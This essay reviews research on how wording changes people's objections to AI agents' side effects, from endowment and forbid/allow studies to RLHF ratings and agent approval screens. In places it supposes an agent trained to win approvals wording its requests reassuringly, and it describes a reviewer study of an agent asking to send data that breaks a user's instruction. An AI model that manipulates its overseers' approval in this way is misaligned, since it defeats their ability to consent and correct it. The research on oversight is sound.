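Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed a related account, *query theory*, in 2007. People work out what a thing is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why would I keep this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?" Recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the other, so people think of more reasons in answer to a question when they ask it first than when they ask it second.

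Johnson and his colleagues used this view to explain the endowment effect. In the usual experiment, some people receive a mug and name a price at which they would sell it, while others choose between the mug and various sums of money. The owners typically demand at least twice as much as the choosers would give up for the mug. Johnson and his colleagues found that owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and choosers of reasons to take the money. The reasons people listed predicted their prices.

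The researchers then had people list their reasons in a set order. The endowment effect disappeared when owners had to start with the reasons for taking the money, and choosers with the reasons for having the mug. In another experiment, the order of the questions produced a similar gap between people who didn't own anything.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between remarks and answers, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the prices changed with it. A measurement theorist could still say that telling people which reasons to list first biases them by hinting at what matters. Still, like the experiment's instructions, a question's wording could easily affect which reasons people consider first, even if nobody intends it. "The agent will delete 300 old drafts" invites the team to think first about what it might lose, while "The agent will free space by deleting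 300 old drafts" invites it to think first about the space.

### Where answers should shift most

If people form their objections while answering, the wording should matter most when they have the least knowledge or experience to draw on. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. In one experiment he describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and gave each a cash value. Few people have put a price on clean air, and 41% chose the air but gave the computer a higher cash value.

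Zaller and Feldman expect steadier answers on "doorstep" issues, which are close enough to everyday life that most people have already thought about them. Converse's interviews fit this, since opinions on jobs and school desegregation were steadier than opinions on foreign aid, and people who brought up an issue unprompted had steadier opinions still. In *Belief systems today*, Kinder (2006) thinks researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction as to non-attitudes.

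On this view, someone who once lost a month's work to a deleted folder should object to deletions however the agent describes them. The same person may not yet have an opinion on whether an agent can change who sees the team's calendar, so the wording of that question should affect their answer. Wording should also matter when two values conflict, such as when an agent asks to skip a security check so that a release goes out on time.

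The effect of familiarity can't distinguish between the first two views, since the discovered preference hypothesis also predicts that practice will reduce framing effects. Ambivalence looks like a better test. In experiments that Zaller and Feldman cite, an earlier question that raised a new consideration moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important. It didn't move other people's answers at all. Sampling predicts this pattern, but the measurement view can also explain it. If a frame pushes everyone equally, only people who were already close to switching will change a yes-or-no answer. A rating scale would separate the explanations better, because an equal push should shift everyone's ratings.

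### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Answers that people construct on the spot can look a lot like settled ones. In Zaller and Feldman's model, a person with 80% of their considerations favoring one answer will give that answer about 80% of the time over many interviews. Someone who holds the measurement view could call this long-run tendency the person's true objection. If someone's answers are consistent with each other and predict what they do next, it's hard to say what a settled preference would add.

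One problem with this is that the 40% tendency in the table is for a perfectly neutral wording, which nobody knows how to write. Every real question has some value of *w*, so a person who always hears the same wording will have a stable tendency that is partly due to the wording.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made a more general reply in 2003. They played people an unpleasant noise through headphones and asked whether they would, hypothetically, listen to it again for a certain sum, which was 10 cents for some people and 50 cents for others. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to the noise for various lengths of time. Those first asked about 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those first asked about 10. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer. The researchers called this *coherent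 arbitrariness*, meaning that an irrelevant number helps to set people's first answer and their later answers are then consistent with it.

An AI system could easily mistake such answers for settled objections. Suppose its first question leads a user to tolerate losing 50 drafts. The user might then tolerate losing more log files than drafts, and fewer contracts than drafts, and a model fitted to these answers would predict the next one well. If the first question had led the user to tolerate losing 500 drafts, a model fitted to the resulting answers might have predicted just as well while allowing ten times the damage. Checking whether the answers are consistent with each other therefore can't show which starting point to trust.

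How often this happens is less clear. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List found a weaker effect when they repeated the noise experiment in 2014.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a parallel in RLHF. It describes experiments on *choice blindness*, in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected and see whether the person notices. The annotators didn't detect the swaps, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard measures of their quality. Someone with a firm preference between two chatbot replies ought to notice when the rejected one is presented as their choice, though an annotator who has rated dozens of replies may have forgotten which one they picked.

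## The view that different questions deserve different answers

Someone who holds either of the first two views can agree that a team member's answer shouldn't depend on whether the agent says "delete 300 old drafts" or "keep 97% of the files". On the third view, a team member may have good reason to answer the two questions differently, and it is a mistake to expect the same answer to both.

### What a choice of words gives away

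A glass that is half full is also half empty. But people don't choose between the two phrases at random. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, call two descriptions *logically equivalent* if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. Logically equivalent descriptions are *information equivalent* only if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. When the choice does give such information, Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are information equivalent, and that many well-known pairs of frames are not.

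The argument needs only Bayes' rule. Let C be a fact that matters to the listener, and suppose that speakers choose frame A over frame B more often when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows that C is more probable after the listener hears A than after the listener hears B:

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose a colleague supervises the agent and writes its questions to the team. She has doubts about one cleanup in five, and she writes "delete" for 80% of those and 40% of the rest. With these invented figures, the probability that she has doubts is 33% if she writes "delete" and 8% if she writes "keep". The team already knows how many files the drive holds, but not what she thinks of the plan or whether 300 is a lot for one cleanup, so someone who is warier when she writes "delete" is responding to evidence.

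Experiments support both halves of this account. Sher and McKenzie studied speakers by having people roll a loaded die six times and describe the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When exactly three rolls came up black, 83% of people with the mostly white die described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people with the mostly black die. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would have expected.

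Listeners pick up on this habit. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 study in which McKenzie and Nelson told people that the amount of water in a glass had changed. Some read that a speaker then called the glass "half empty", and others read "half full". Those who read "half empty" were more likely to infer that the glass had started full. People also drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full", which makes sense because speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the more unusual choice.

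Sher and McKenzie later tested this with real water. Each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one so that both held the same amount, and then had to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. They didn't know what the experiment was about, so they weren't trying to give the answer the researchers wanted.

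A frame can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In another of their experiments, people read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, and then reported its record to a manager. Both teams had the same success rate, but people were much more likely to report the record as a number of successes when the team was brilliant. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably take this as a mild recommendation.

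None of this proves that such inferences cause framing effects, but a 2017 study by Leong and others, which McKenzie and colleagues also describe, came closer. One group rated a basketball player as more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed lower. A third group saw the player's full record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with one of those guesses as background information. They rated him higher when the guess came from someone who had read "made". Nobody had framed the player's record for this group, so the inference was enough by itself to produce a gap like the first group's.

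People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how well players usually shoot. But they were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The best-known framing effect is harder to explain this way. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when it was worded "200 people will be saved" and by 22% when it was worded "400 people will die".

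The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that many people read these numbers as minimums. A programme that will save *at least* 200 people might save more, while one in which *at least* 400 will die can save at most 200. Under this reading the first programme is better, so it is sensible to prefer it.

Mandel asked people how they had understood the number in a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone. Of those asked, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". Only the people who had read it as "at least" showed a framing effect. In another experiment, 58% chose the certain option when it was described in terms of people saved, and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. When the word "exactly" was added, the figures were 59% and 43%, which halved the gap from 32 to 16 percentage points.

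That experiment had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated it with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already been using the word in his classes. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people, but 25% chose the same programme when it was described by the number of deaths.

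Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of the outcome, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". Earlier studies, most of them small, typically found that this eliminated the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested complete descriptions on 1,697 American adults in four scenarios about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. With the standard descriptions, people chose the gamble 23.7 percentage points more often when the options described losses than when they described gains. With complete descriptions, the gap was 9.9 points. So incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the effect, but not all. DeKay's preferred explanation for the rest is that "400 people are not saved" sounds less extreme than "no people are saved".

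Some people do read "200" as "at least 200", but according to Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, this reading justifies their choice only if the words mean that in context. If the sentence gives an exact number, they have misunderstood it, and that is an ordinary measurement error.

The same ambiguity could affect the question about the drive. If the team didn't already know the numbers, "delete 300 old drafts" could mean at least 300, so the outcome might be worse than stated, while "keep 97% of the files" could mean at least 97%, so it might be better. An agent can prevent this by saying it will delete exactly 300 files and keep the other 9,700.

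### When the wording carries no message

Information leakage might explain part of what remains in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore learn something about a speaker's preference from how they described the certain option. But people mostly described the gamble by both lives saved and deaths, whereas the classic problem describes both programmes by lives saved or both by deaths. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown how a frame that covers both options would favour one of them.

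A split-ballot experiment assigns frames at random, so the frame a person sees contains no information about the speaker. Participants usually don't know this, and may respond as they would in conversation. On this account, telling them that a coin toss picked the wording should remove any effect due to information leakage, at least among people who believe it and reason well. Any effect that remained would need another explanation.

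Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, ran a similar test with 73 pairs of students. One student, the messenger, chose how to describe an amount. The other, the guesser, used the description to judge whether the messenger had been comparing the amount with a high or a low level. For the first 16 rounds, both scored a point if the guess was right. For the next 16, the messenger scored only if the guess was wrong. Messengers then stopped choosing descriptions consistently, and guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different descriptions.

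So people can stop treating a frame as evidence when they have reason to distrust it. But the game measured guesses, and a word might still affect how people feel about a deletion even when they learn nothing from the word. A study by McKenzie and colleagues suggests that some effects persist. Participants rated how lean some ground beef was when it was labeled "85% lean" and again when it was labeled "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them both descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let them revise their ratings. Only 15% of participants changed anything, so at least 30% still rated the same beef differently.

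Someone who believes in information leakage could reply that these people were imagining two speakers, each with a reason for their choice of words. On average, the people whose ratings differed thought the difference was slightly reasonable, and hearing arguments for and against barely changed their minds. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people who gave conflicting answers wished to be consistent, but they reported no data on this.

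McKenzie and colleagues have a second defence of framing effects, which works even if the wording gives people no information. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which it stops being worth buying. If one description of the hat leads them to pay $15 for it and another leads them to refuse, neither choice is a mistake. The same could be true of someone who can't say exactly how much free space is worth 300 drafts. This defence is weaker than the first, because it allows answers to differ without giving a reason why they should. It is also close to the view that people construct their preferences, and mainly adds that they aren't wrong to do so.

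How informative an AI agent's wording is depends on who chose it. If a programmer put "delete" into a template a year ago, the word carries no information about these particular drafts, even if the team takes it as a warning. The wording may be more informative if the agent writes its own messages. But if the agent's training rewarded it for getting approvals, the team is in the position of the guessers in the second half of the game, and would do well to ignore how reassuring the message sounds.

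### Permission beforehand, complaint afterwards

When an agent asks a team member, "May I delete the 300 drafts?", it is requesting her consent. If she says yes, she gives up much of her right to complain about the deletion. If she says no, the agent should keep the drafts. When the agent instead says, "I have deleted the 300 drafts. Do you mind?", it is too late for her to give or refuse consent, but she can complain, ask the agent to make up for the loss, or let the matter go.

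Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance somebody will need one of the drafts, and that rewriting it would take 40 hours. The expected loss is two hours. She could free the same amount of space by hand in one hour, so she replies, "No, do not delete." Because of a fault, the agent deletes the drafts before her reply arrives. Three months later the project is over and nobody has needed them. She can now reasonably say, "I do not mind that you did," and still think the agent took a bad risk. If it asked to do the same with next month's project, she should refuse again.

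Her two answers could differ even without any news about the drafts. An hour after the deletion, the risk is the same as before, but objecting can no longer remove it. She may decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble, or that the agent's mistake was understandable. A colleague might instead have said yes if the agent had asked, but complain afterwards because it didn't. He objects to the agent making a decision that belonged to the team, not to losing the drafts.

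An agent would therefore be wrong to treat a lack of complaints as permission, or to conclude from a refusal that the person would have been upset by the deletion.

This reasoning shows that both answers can be right, but it may not explain why people's answers change. She might also say "I don't mind" because of a status quo effect, if she has got used to the emptier drive. Researchers could test this by asking people beforehand how they would feel in three months if the agent had deleted the drafts and nobody had needed them. Someone who correctly predicts that they won't mind has given consistent answers to two different questions, but if people expect to mind and then don't, something else has changed.

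### What stated priorities are good for

An answer can also be a good guide to one thing but not to another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI model's responses were factual, creative, safe or had similar qualities. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening message, and rated each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

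The researchers compared people's stated priorities with two main measures of seven qualities. The first came from the text of each response. For example, a program counted numbers and capitalised words to measure how factual and informative a response was, and phrases that expressed caution to measure safety. The second was how strongly other participants had perceived each quality in responses from the same model.

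People who gave a quality higher priority tended to reward models that others saw as having it, but not responses that scored higher on the text measure of it. When the researchers analysed the measures together, the average coefficient linking priorities to ratings was 0.85 for perceived qualities and 0.00 for the text measures. Most of the text measures were poor matches for what people perceived. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, had almost no relation to how factual people found a response. A researcher who had only the text measures might have concluded from them that people don't know what they want.

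People's priorities also revealed little about how they judged specific features. Longer responses got higher ratings, but the survey had never asked about length, and people's relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded it. Their own requests did predict this, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones.

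Individual choices were still hard to predict. A general model that ignored people's stated priorities put pairs of responses in the right order 65.8% of the time, and adding the priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a report of someone's preferences by how they intend to use it.

The comparison calls for caution, partly because an average of many people's perceptions is steadier than a crude word count, which could explain part of the average's advantage. Models that people saw as strong on one quality also tended to seem strong on the others, although a link remained after the researchers removed this general impression of quality. The participants were also rating chat responses, which is very different from objecting to lost files.

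Still, the same problem could easily arise with side effects. A user who tells an agent to "be careful with my work" may accurately describe what they would later praise or criticise. But the agent can't tell from the instruction whether drafts from two years ago count as work, so asking directly about old drafts would probably be more useful.

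## Does rewording a side effect change who objects to it?

An agent could ask directly about old drafts by saying "Do you allow me to delete old drafts?" or "Do you forbid me to delete old drafts?" Answering no to the first seems to express the same objection as answering yes to the second. But survey researchers have compared questions like these since the 1940s, and many people object when asked one but not when asked the other.

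### Forbidding and not allowing

In the classic comparison, published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?*, a CBS News column, that 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them.

These two figures put a lower limit on how many people the wording affected. If everyone had answered both questions, and neither answer had influenced the other, people who objected both times would count towards both percentages and cancel out of the gap. The 21-point gap would then be the share who said no to both questions minus the share who said yes to both. So at least 21% of people would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them.

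People like this could unintentionally decide whether the agent deletes the drafts. Suppose a team member has no strong opinion and would say no to both of the agent's questions. The agent would keep the drafts if it asked whether she allows the deletion, but delete them if it asked whether she forbids it.

Later surveys found large gaps between "forbid" and "not allow" on some subjects and almost none on others. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic cites, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. In New Zealand that year, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. But in the American survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic thinks double-digit gaps are the exception.

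Rugg's effect has replicated well with his own question. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes a project that repeated 13 psychological findings, including Rugg's, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that his effect appeared in all 36 samples, across ten countries and seven languages. So the gap seems to depend more on the subject of the question than on who answers it.

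The language researcher Bregje Holleman pooled the experiments on "forbid" and "allow" since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*. She found that the effect was large on average but varied enormously between experiments. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) explain in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that anyone running a new experiment should expect a gap in the usual direction but can't predict its size, and that the gap will be reversed in some experiments.

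Other pairs of opposites are no easier to predict. Earlier researchers had often found the reverse of Rugg's pattern with them, since people tended to agree with whatever statement they read. Kamoen and colleagues analysed twelve Dutch experiments, in each of which about 200 people read a text and rated it on up to thirteen qualities. Some people rated positive statements ("the text is personal"), others rated negative ones ("the text is impersonal"), and a third group placed the text on a scale between the two words. On a scale of about seven points, people judged a text to be 0.59 points more personal when the statement called it impersonal. But only five of the thirteen pairs showed an effect that held across the experiments, and in those five, people were more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one.

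If that carried over to AI agents, a team would judge a deletion more mildly when asked whether it was "harmful" than when asked whether it was "harmless". Nobody seems to have tested those words on side effects, and with five pairs out of thirteen it would be risky to assume the same result, so an engineer can't look up a word's bias and correct for it.

### Why people refuse to do either

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's textbook illustration *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". This fits the view that people construct their objections, because the word brings to mind a reason they might not otherwise have considered.

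In *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed a simpler explanation, that the gap comes from indifferent people, who support neither a ban nor permission. They backed this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. If they are right, rewording the question about the drafts will change the answers of people who hardly mind either way, but not those of determined objectors. There may be a lot of people who hardly mind.

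Holleman asked whether "forbid" and "allow" questions measure different attitudes or only lead people to express the same attitude differently. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, she studied how people's answers to the two kinds of question were correlated, first on environmental issues and then on ethnic groups. If "forbid" questions measured a separate attitude, a person's answer to one should predict their answers to other "forbid" questions better than their answers to "allow" questions. She concluded that both kinds measure the same attitude. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports further experiments with the same result and concludes that the two kinds of question are equally valid.

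Suppose, for example, that people's objections to losing the drafts range in strength from 0 to 10. They say yes to "Do you forbid it?" only if their objection is above 7, but they say no to "Do you allow it?" if it is above 4. Someone at 6 objects to the deletion when asked whether they allow it, but not when asked whether they forbid it, although their objection is equally strong both times. In the survey equation, the biases of the two frames differ by 3 points. Holleman's results are among the best evidence for the measurement view, because she looked for a change of attitude and didn't find one.

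These results don't show which question an agent should trust. As Kalton and Schuman note in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982), researchers can, in principle, check answers against another source only when the question is factual, so they have no such check on whether the cut-off should be 4 or 7.

The third view is that the person at 6 may also be right both times. Forbidding something means banning it, while refusing to allow it may only mean withholding approval, and most people neither ban nor approve much of what their neighbours do. This view seems reasonable for speeches and marriages. It is harder to apply to the agent, which must either delete the drafts or leave them alone, so somebody has to decide which it does when people neither forbid nor allow the deletion.

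There is also some evidence that the verb affects how people think before they answer. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in Polish with 655 people. Participants gave their opinion on forbidding or allowing something, such as barbecues in public parks, genetically modified organisms or euthanasia, then read arguments on both sides and gave their opinion again. Those asked about forbidding changed their opinions more. In the third experiment, they also judged the two sides' arguments more evenly, while those asked about allowing gave more credit to arguments they already agreed with.

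The researchers suspect that people have learned to associate "forbid" with fines and having to stop what they are doing, so the word makes them more careful. The wording changed how people used reasons, not just how they reported a conclusion, which favours the construction view. This finding is compatible with Holleman's results if people mostly report an existing attitude when they answer straight away, but form a new one when they have fresh arguments to consider. An agent that sets out the arguments for and against a deletion would put its user in the second situation.

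### When one word brings a value to mind

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Rugg's comparison in the 1970s and also tried a subtler change. In a 1974 telephone survey, they asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. The share who said yes was 65.8% when the question was whether he should "be allowed to speak" and 71.7% when it was whether he should "be allowed the freedom to speak". The decision is the same in both versions, and the second only adds a reminder that freedom is at stake.

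Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in the United States and ten other countries, using random samples of the population instead of volunteers. The word "freedom" again raised support in the United States, and also in Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers had predicted that the word would raise support only where people attach special importance to freedom, which they judged from a survey of European values and the words of national anthems. The results fit this prediction, but eleven countries are few for testing it, and an anthem is a rough guide to what people value today.

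If their explanation is right, it supports Zaller and Feldman's account, in which a question works by bringing considerations to mind. A word can only remind people of a reason they already have. The measurement view could describe the same results by giving each country a different bias, but it wouldn't have predicted which countries would have one. By the same logic, "delete 300 old drafts, including Maria's" should raise objections mainly among people who care about Maria's work. (That wording also gives the team a new fact, so it would be a poor test of framing.)

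Frankovic describes polls in which CBS News and *The New York Times* asked Americans whether the Iraq war had been worth the costs. They described the war's outcome to half of the respondents as "the result of the war" and to the other half as "removing Saddam Hussein from power". Early in the war, more people thought it worthwhile when the question mentioned Saddam Hussein. In later polls the difference was small or absent. People may have formed firmer opinions by then, as both the measurement view and the construction view would predict, or they may have come to see his removal as a smaller part of what the war had done.

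Asking another question first can change people's answers more than changing a word does. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the country should admit communist news reporters, but 73% did if they had first answered a question about whether a communist country should admit American ones. Answering that question first brings fairness to mind and makes it awkward to demand something for one's own side and refuse it to the other. The project that repeated Rugg's experiment also repeated this one, and the effect was statistically significant in only 36% of samples, though it was clear when the researchers combined them. An agent that asks for several permissions in a row may therefore get a different answer about the drafts depending on what it asked just before.

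### Side effects of medicines

Medical researchers have studied the wording of side effects for longer than computer scientists have, because leaflets have to describe a drug's risks to people deciding whether to take it. In the European Union, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, but most patients don't know this. In 2004 Peter Knapp, David Raynor and Dianne Berry told some heart patients that constipation was a common side effect of a drug and told others the percentage. The first group estimated the chance at about 34% on average, and the second at about 8%. People who read the verbal description also thought worse of the medicine.

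"Common" and a percentage give a patient different information, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. Someone who thinks that a third of patients will suffer has good reason to object to the drug, but that risk doesn't exist. The measurement view explains this best, and it suggests printing the number as an easy remedy. An agent that warns of a "small chance" that somebody will need the drafts can be misunderstood in the same way.

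The same risk can be described as 10 in 100 people who have a side effect or 90 in 100 who don't. Annette O'Connor and her colleagues compared these two kinds of wording in 1996 with patients who had chronic heart or lung disease and were considering a flu vaccine. One group read what percentage of people stay free of flu and of side effects, and the other read what percentage get them. About the same share of each group got vaccinated. The trial is a weak test of whether wording changes objections, because it reworded the benefit along with the harm, and the effects of the two changes may have cancelled out.

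But the patients who read the positive version expected fewer side effects, and later reported fewer and missed less work. In medicine, a description can change the side effect itself, because people who expect to feel ill are more likely to notice or develop symptoms. Describing the drafts differently won't restore them, so engineers shouldn't assume that findings about medicines apply to files.

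### Wording in the ratings that train AI

The people whose judgements train AI systems are also answering a question worded in a particular way. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing only the question would change which behaviour people picked. Participants watched pairs of short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, and gained 1 for each coin it picked up and 50 for reaching its destination. All participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to value.

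Such paths can sensibly be compared by their score so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose the destination is five squares away. One path uses three moves to collect two coins and ends up six squares from the destination, with a score of −1. The other moves three squares closer and scores −3. The first path has the better score so far. But if the vehicle then goes straight to its destination, it finishes with 43 points after the first path and 45 after the second, so the second path reflects better decisions. Most RLHF systems assume that people choose by the score so far. If people are judging the decisions instead, the system will infer their values incorrectly.

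The researchers randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Compared with the first question, the second moved choices slightly towards the path with the better score so far, and the shift was statistically significant. The third moved them slightly towards the path with better decisions, but the difference could easily have been chance. Showing people each path's score, or training them to compare paths in a certain way, had a much clearer effect on their choices.

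A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Ten people answered each version. The researchers meant one new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider how well off the vehicle was at the end of the path. It moved people's choices only slightly in that direction, but it produced a significant shift towards judging the quality of the decisions, which the researchers had not wanted.

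In most respects, this experiment favours the view that the questions differ in substance. A path can have better immediate outcomes and still reflect worse decision-making, so people can pick different paths for the two questions without contradicting themselves. The small effect of the wording is more surprising. The evidence is thin either way, because the statistical tests compared individual choices and each person made many of them, so there were fewer independent observations than choices.

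Small shifts might still matter once a system learns from them. In the first experiment, systems trained on answers to either of the reworded questions found near-optimal routes more often than those trained on answers to "Which path do you prefer?", as long as the system interpreted the answers in the way the question was designed for. The follow-up had mixed results. It also shows that engineers will have to test a new wording, because they can't tell what it does just by reading it.

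### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in judgements of harm using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. A program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning picked out seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged the two requests equivalent in three pairs, and one more harmful than the other in the remaining four. There were 281 cases in which the same person rated both requests in an equivalent pair, and in 16.7% of them the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

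| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues take the large differences as a sign of constructed preferences. On the app requests, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 points because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. If one wording had made the request sound worse to everybody, the average would have moved more. The wording may have affected different people in opposite ways, but careless or random ratings would produce the same pattern.

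To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how much people's ratings change when the wording stays the same. PluriHarms doesn't include repeated ratings of the same wording, but the PRISM dataset does. In one case, a person rated an identical exchange, in which a user said hello and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers chose to examine such cases because the ratings differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common this is. But they show that people sometimes change their ratings a great deal with no rewording.

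Only the reactor requests moved the average by much, and it isn't clear that they mean the same thing. One asked for steps to override the boron controls and quickly increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms". The other asked for a plan to get the most power out of the reactor while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". An engineer might well think disabling a shutdown system is worse than ignoring an alarm. Someone who knows little about reactors may think they are meant to produce power. The lower average for the second request could come from the wording, the difference in content or both.

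The other two pairs have similar problems. Only one of the app requests stated that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses. In the Goldman Sachs pair, one question was about the degrees senior executives usually have, and the other was about where the current chief executive studied. People rated these different questions alike because both are harmless. That leaves two pairs that could have revealed a framing effect, but the program had matched them for similar meaning, which doesn't ensure that they describe the same facts.

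The researchers also surveyed 15 people. Across two pairs of requests, the average shift in ratings was 17.7 points, and one of the shifts was statistically significant. But they report that only about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more when the wording changed. It is hard to see how two people could have produced such a large average shift.

Their finding about who gives inconsistent ratings may matter more in practice. People whose ratings of similar requests varied more than usual rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than others. Removing the most inconsistent people changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. Demographics and political views were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent, so an AI company couldn't easily screen for it.

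Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistent answers tend to be permissive. The rating scale could explain part of it. Someone who rates every dangerous request 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who finds the same requests moderately harmful can vary their ratings in either direction. If engineers kept only the consistent raters, they might select people with extreme opinions and so train the model on more objections than most people have.

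### More facts, or the same facts in a better order

The clearest results on AI agents come from approval requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteer reviewers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, a user had asked the agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it had built from raw invoice rows. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name was unremarkable, but approving the request would give the auditor data that the user had wanted to keep private.

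Each person used one of four approval screens for 12 decisions, half of which concerned unsafe actions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. Text just above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the screen highlighted the log steps that showed this. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's instruction.

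| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the added facts, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. Consistent with the third view, this is a response to different information rather than a framing effect.

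The last step is closer to a test of framing because the facts stayed the same. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the reorganised screen. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The reorganised screen probably helped, but it may have made no difference or done slight harm. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

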